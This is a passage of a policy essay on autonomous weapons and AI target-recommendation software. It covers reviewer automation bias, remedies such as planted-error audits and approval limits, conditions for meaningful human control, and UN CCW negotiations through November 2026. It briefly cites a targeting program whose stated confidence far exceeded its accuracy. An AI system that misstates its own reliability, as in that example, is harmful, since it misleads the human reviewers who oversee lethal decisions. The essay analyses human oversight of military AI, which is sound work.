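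Work's comparison is weaker for everyday targeting. With the same software in the same place, an officer who approves each strike can catch some errors that an autonomous drone would act on. Machine advice becomes more dangerous than the drone when it covers far more targets than the drone could attack, or when the officer's approval leads everyone else to stop checking. Work was also too dismissive of autonomous weapons. He said that an unsupervised weapon that chose its own targets did not exist and might not be feasible. That claim would be hard to defend now if Ukrainian intelligence is right about Russia's V2U drone.

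### Which remedies would help?

One remedy is to show reviewers how uncertain the software is, and people do respond to such information. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers chose the description independently of whether the advice was right, so the cadets could not use it to judge a particular answer, and a misleading description could have the same effect.

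The Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence while it was right about a quarter of the time would have misled an attentive officer more than a careless one. A reviewer would learn more from a record of tests in similar conditions, such as "right in 60 of 200 trials in snow", or a warning that no such tests exist, than from a confidence score. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The review favours designs that make people check the answer for themselves.

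Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the software's label. An officer would look at an unmarked picture of the truck, write "lorry, probably timber", and only then learn that the software had labeled it "launcher". The disagreement would be a reason to request another picture. This takes more time, and it can't work for a launcher that the officer would never have found without the software's alert. A possible compromise is to show the officer where to look but withhold the label.

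A second reviewer can also help, but less than it seems if no staff are added. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 percent of errors in 4.8 minutes. If the same staff review every case twice, each reviewer has 2.4 minutes. If that reduces each reviewer's catch rate to 60 percent and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84 percent, only four percentage points more. If both rely on the same outdated record, they may catch no more errors than one would. The commander who approved the *Vincennes* attack by radio was a second reviewer who relied on the same information as the first. The second reviewer should therefore have a different source, such as another ship's radar or a recent photograph, even if that means double-checking fewer cases.

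Limiting the number of approvals is the most direct way to deal with the shortage of time. If a review takes 4.8 minutes, ten reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day, and the commander could forbid the staff to approve more. But some real targets would then go unattacked. In the example, the limit would exclude 9,000 recommendations, about 8,100 of them correct. That would be unacceptable in defence against incoming missiles, so the limit would need an exception there. For a list of fixed buildings, the limit usually means a delay of a day or more, which the army can shorten by hiring reviewers. The limit also needs protection from wartime pressure, or commanders will raise it on the first busy day.

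Audit records can correct mistaken accounts of a strike, though only after it has happened. The crew of the *Vincennes* first reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet and sending a military code. The tapes, which also recorded which buttons the operators had pressed, showed that neither was true. By contrast, investigators of the Patriot incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes. For targeting software, a useful record would include what the reviewer saw, how long the case was open, what evidence the reviewer consulted, and whether anyone objected. It should also include rejected recommendations, so that people can measure how often reviewers turn down sound advice.

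An army can't tell from records alone how many errors reviewers miss, because some errors never come to light. It could find out by planting known errors in the queue and blocking any weapon from being assigned to them. The Defense Science Board recommended something similar for Patriot training, with complex scenarios that included surprises crews hadn't been briefed on. If reviewers approve 40 of 50 planted timber lorries, the commander knows they are catching about a fifth of such errors and can slow the queue or add staff.

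## What should count as human control, and should international law require it?

People have meaningful control over a weapon when someone knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful, can keep the weapon within limits where that judgment holds, and will answer for the result. Approving each shot is not always necessary, and it is not enough on its own. No treaty explicitly requires human control of autonomous weapons yet. Most governments want such a treaty, but the United States and Russia oppose binding rules. In November 2026, the parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument, which may be voluntary.

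### Five conditions for control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted to rule out weapons that nobody directs, and also operators who press a button whenever a computer tells them to. The phrase has no agreed definition, but five conditions recur in the debate, and an inspector could test each of them:

- Before the launch, the commander can say what the weapon may attack, what else in the area resembles it and where civilians are. The inspector could compare these answers with a recording of the area during the attack.
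- Tests in similar conditions show how the weapon behaves, including how often it picks the wrong object.
- The weapon cannot leave a set area, search for longer than a set time or exceed a set number of attacks.
- People can stop the weapon before it does harm. A drill with a stopwatch would show whether they can.
- A named person had the information to make the decision and the authority to refuse, and will answer for it.

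The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers many of the same points. It lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon or make it disable itself, and a responsible chain of command. Under the draft, the weapon also must not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during the flight, without human intervention.

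The knowledge condition has been the hardest to secure. Article 36 (2025) objected that an earlier draft did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects where they use it. In September 2026 the group's chair weakened the wording on understanding. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A weapon with a good manual might meet that wording even if the commander had not read the manual and did not understand the weapon.

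States also disagree about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether control could sometimes be indirect, for instance exercised before the weapon selects a target. If control always had to be direct, even a ship's defensive gun would be hard to justify.

### A gun, a drone and a list

The question of what counts as human control arises for an anti-missile gun on a warship, a drone searching a city for rocket launchers mounted on lorries, and a list of 300 buildings that software has nominated and officers have approved.

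| Condition | Anti-missile gun | Drone searching a city | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good, if the crew knows what is flying nearby | Poor, because traffic changes during the flight | Depends on what the officer examined |
| Predictability | Good after realistic tests | Poor in unfamiliar streets | Unknown unless someone checks a sample |
| Limits | The gun's range, and the time it is switched on | Only those the commander sets | Only if approvals expire |
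| Intervention | Probably too late for the first burst | Often too late | Good until the weapon is on its way |
| Responsibility | The captain who switched it on | The commander who launched it | The officer who approved the building |

If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres on a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has five seconds before impact, too little time to usefully review the shot. The captain still controls a good deal by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic, but less if friendly aircraft are nearby, as they were in the Patriot accidents.

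Limiting where and for how long the drone searches can greatly reduce the risk of a false match, even though its software is no more accurate. Suppose the software misidentifies one harmless vehicle in 10,000 as a launcher. If the commander confines the drone to an industrial estate for 20 minutes and it scans 500 vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is about 5 percent. If it searches the whole city for six hours and scans 20,000, that chance rises to about 86 percent, and the commander should expect two false matches on average.

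A stop button may not give an operator real control. A drone that dives at a lorry from 300 metres at 40 metres a second hits it in 7.5 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to notice a bus nearby and cancel the attack cannot stop it in time. Designers could make the drone circle for 30 seconds before diving, and the delay would matter little unless the lorry was about to leave.

The list may be under less human control than the gun, even though a person approves every building on it and anyone in the chain can cancel a strike before launch. If the officer spent 20 seconds on each building, investigators can blame the officer for signing, but the officer didn't know what was inside. Approvals can also become outdated, since a family can move into a building between its approval on Monday and the strike on Thursday.

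Tight limits on area and time can therefore make up for a slow stop button, because little changes in a small area within a few minutes. But an operator who can't tell that the target is a bus has no reason to press the button, and nothing makes up for that missing knowledge. A rule that required only a human click before each attack would wrongly forbid the gun and permit the list.

### Can people make the legal judgments in advance?

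Supporters of strict limits argue that machines can't apply the law of war. Proportionality, for example, depends partly on the military value of destroying a target, such as a launcher. No sensor can measure that value because it depends on the commander's plans.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander makes this judgment when deploying the weapon, so the machine doesn't have to. Like the American argument for "judgment", this reply works for a 20-minute search of an industrial estate that the commander knows is empty on Sundays, but not for a six-hour search of a city.

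The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes, as a partial solution, limiting autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus, unlike a tank, can become a military objective by carrying soldiers and then lose that status before a weapon strikes. The restriction would prevent many mistakes about an object's status, but it wouldn't settle proportionality, because striking a tank beside a queue of refugees could still cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.

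A soldier who is wounded or surrenders can gain legal protection from attack within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. One danger is that a weapon unable to recognise surrender would in effect give no quarter, leaving no survivors.

The best reply is that people are poor at this too. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Russia's delegate made a broader claim in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

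Guidance software has helped drones in Ukraine hit the objects their pilots chose, but there is little public evidence that machines choose targets better than people do. Autonomous weapons should be compared with guided drones whose pilots pick the target, not with unguided shells. Those drones already have most of the precision, so autonomous target selection helps mainly when jamming has cut the link to the pilot or there are too few pilots. Arkin's robot would hold its fire only if its owners were willing to lose it.

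### Who answers for a mistake?

Another argument is that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone to be accountable for each death. The programmer may not have been able to predict the attack, the commander didn't choose the victim, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

Legal responsibility stays with people, as the ICRC and the expert group's draft both affirm. Fault is hard to prove, however, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. If a well-tested drone unexpectedly hits an ambulance, it is possible that neither the commander nor the engineer has committed a crime.

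The same is true when a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a house. The state can still owe compensation if it broke the law, even when no individual is guilty. Good test results can also make it harder to escape blame. A commander who knew the drone's error rate and sent it to examine 20,000 vehicles should have expected about two false matches, and can't honestly call them unforeseeable. If nobody tested the drone, the commander can claim ignorance more easily, unless the law treats launching an untested weapon as a fault in itself.

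Sometimes no one is held responsible even when people make all the decisions, as has been the case so far with the Minab strike. The responsibility argument therefore supports duties to test both targeting software and weapons, keep records, and name a person who decides. It doesn't by itself justify banning a weapon whose users meet those duties. The GGE on LAWS included a duty to investigate and report incidents in its December draft, although each state would investigate itself.

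### Is it wrong for an algorithm to kill?

According to the objection from dignity, when a weapon kills a man because he matches a profile, it treats him as an object to sort, since nobody has considered him as a person or had the chance to spare him. Better testing can't answer this objection. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, called life-and-death decisions by an algorithm "a moral red line that we cannot cross" and said that better technology could not fix the problem, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026).

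Critics of the dignity argument reply that war has never offered its victims much consideration. A howitzer crew does not see the people it kills, and Russian drone pilots around Kherson killed civilians they could see. If an autonomous weapon killed eight civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, they would ask why the dignity of the eight should outweigh the lives of the other two.

A defender of the dignity argument can accept the deaths of two more people to uphold the principle, though that is hard to defend to their families. Or the defender can doubt that anyone could establish such a figure before deploying the weapon. That doubt is reasonable at present, but it turns the moral objection into one about evidence, which better evidence could overcome. The stronger version of the argument concerns the attacker's obligations. A society may refuse to let machines choose people to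 kill for the same reason that it refuses to let them pass death sentences, even if their error rate is low.

The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that search for people and has little force against a gun that shoots at missiles. It is harder to apply to weapons between these two cases. A drone that searches for tanks also kills their crews, and nobody has considered those people individually either.

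### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states favour a two-tier approach, which Switzerland describes in the United Nations transcript as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. States disagree about what belongs in each tier.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those that target people. Its wording for the second ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which echoes the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if they operated under human supervision and within limits on their targets, area and duration.

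The first tier in the December draft is much narrower. It prohibits weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of war, and the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. States already have these duties. Restating them could still be useful, because it would prevent a government from arguing that old rules don't fit new machines. But the ICRC is right that a treaty that only restated the law would add few protections.

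Under the ICRC's plan, the anti-missile gun would stay legal, and a drone that hunts tanks in a small area for a short time might too. A drone that hunts fighters on foot would be illegal, even if its makers claimed it never made mistakes. The December draft would allow that drone if its users could comply with existing law. Neither plan would affect the approved list of buildings.

Weapons that target people may spread beyond armies, which is one reason to ban them. The ICRC warns that police forces could use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told WUWM that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons. A treaty wouldn't stop people from building their own, but it could reduce the number of factory-made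 weapons available to steal or resell, particularly if it controlled exports. Armenia told the expert group in September that it would have welcomed wording on transfers.

### What governments want

The United States prefers its own standard of appropriate human judgment and opposes a binding treaty. At the November conference, it proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, according to WUWM. The best argument for guidelines is that states can revise them as they learn how the weapons behave, while a treaty drafted too early might prohibit a weapon that would have spared civilians. But a government can ignore guidelines it finds inconvenient, and five years is a long time when developers can update a drone's software in weeks.

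Russia says that existing law is sufficient. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says he sees no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He calls human control an important element of compliance but says each state should decide what form it takes. Russia's acceptance of human control is therefore nearly impossible to test, since any arrangement a state chose would qualify.

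China's position is less clear. In the same transcript, its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a mandate that all parties could accept. In 2018 China had proposed banning weapons that, among other criteria, could not be stopped once started and could learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Very few weapons would meet that description, and an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, even one that no operator could reach in time.

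Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control, prohibits autonomous weapons that target people and refers explicitly to human rights law. But in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the group's representative urged states to adopt the existing draft and leave these additions for later negotiations. This was sensible for a campaign that feared losing the whole text.

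Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the November conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria argued in September that separate national approaches could undermine international law, and that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. By then, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but it works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

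### Ten years of talks

In December 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) created an expert group on autonomous weapons. It first met in November 2017 and in 2019 agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons. States still disagreed about what to do next. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists proposals ranging from a binding treaty to no further legal measures. The ICRC considered the convention's 2021 review conference a missed opportunity to move towards binding rules.

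In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. Soon afterwards the parties gave the group until 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group would meet for ten days a year and adopt its report by consensus. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, Stop Killer Robots criticised these terms as the lowest common denominator. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, began a rolling text in 2024 and revised it as states commented.

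The most important cuts came in the final week of talks. On 3 September 2026 the chair removed the main passage on manufacture and transfer, a paragraph that in the December version said states "shall refrain" from making, buying or transferring weapons they couldn't use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

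The parties adopted the final text by consensus on the night of 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, requires human judgment and control, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But according to Human Rights Watch, the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

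These cuts weaken two of the five conditions in particular. Without predictability and reliability, the text is less specific about how well a weapon must perform before people can claim to control it. Investigators may also find it harder to learn why a weapon attacked an ambulance if the text omits traceability. The cuts also removed the reference to ethics, which had given the dignity argument a place in the text beyond the general appeal to humanity in the law of war.

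The negotiators changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", wording that could suggest that a machine may supply the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The final text's legal scope is less certain. Human Rights Watch says states narrowed it from all international law to only the law of war. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could also include human rights law. The broader reading would give people more protection, for instance when an occupying army uses these weapons for policing.

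### The November 2026 compromise

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

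Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one. Campaigners were harsher, and one called the deal a "nothing burger". That is slightly unfair, because the group was previously asked to write elements of an instrument and now has to develop the instrument itself. But the United States and Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

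No state has such a veto in the UN General Assembly, where support for rules is much wider. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement in Anews. The resolutions aren't binding, but they show that the deadlock in Geneva is due more to the consensus rule than to the balance of opinion.

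Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could include a ban on targeting people, but the United States and Russia would probably not join. Russia says that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive. Such a treaty can still influence countries that don't join, by making a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. But governments may be more likely to leave it when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

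### Software that recommends targets

Almost none of these proposals would regulate decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender, which don't engage targets themselves. If an army loaded machine-written target profiles into a drone and let it search, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the GGE on LAWS characterisation, which specifies that setting a target's parameters doesn't exclude a system. The characterisation wouldn't cover an army giving pilots a target list from the same software.

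The December draft calls for states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. This is odd, since officers who approve a machine-generated target list are at least as likely to trust it too much as operators of those weapons are. The legal duty to take precautions still applies to these officers, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't specifically require anyone to measure the software's errors.

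The main international text that covers decision-support software is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which applies to military AI generally. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and train people to recognise automation bias. They also say they will build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

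If states followed the declaration, the officer with the list of 300 buildings would know the software's limits and be trained to recognize when to doubt it. But the declaration isn't binding, bans nothing and has no inspectors. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum review time, so a government could endorse it and still give its officers 20 seconds for each building.
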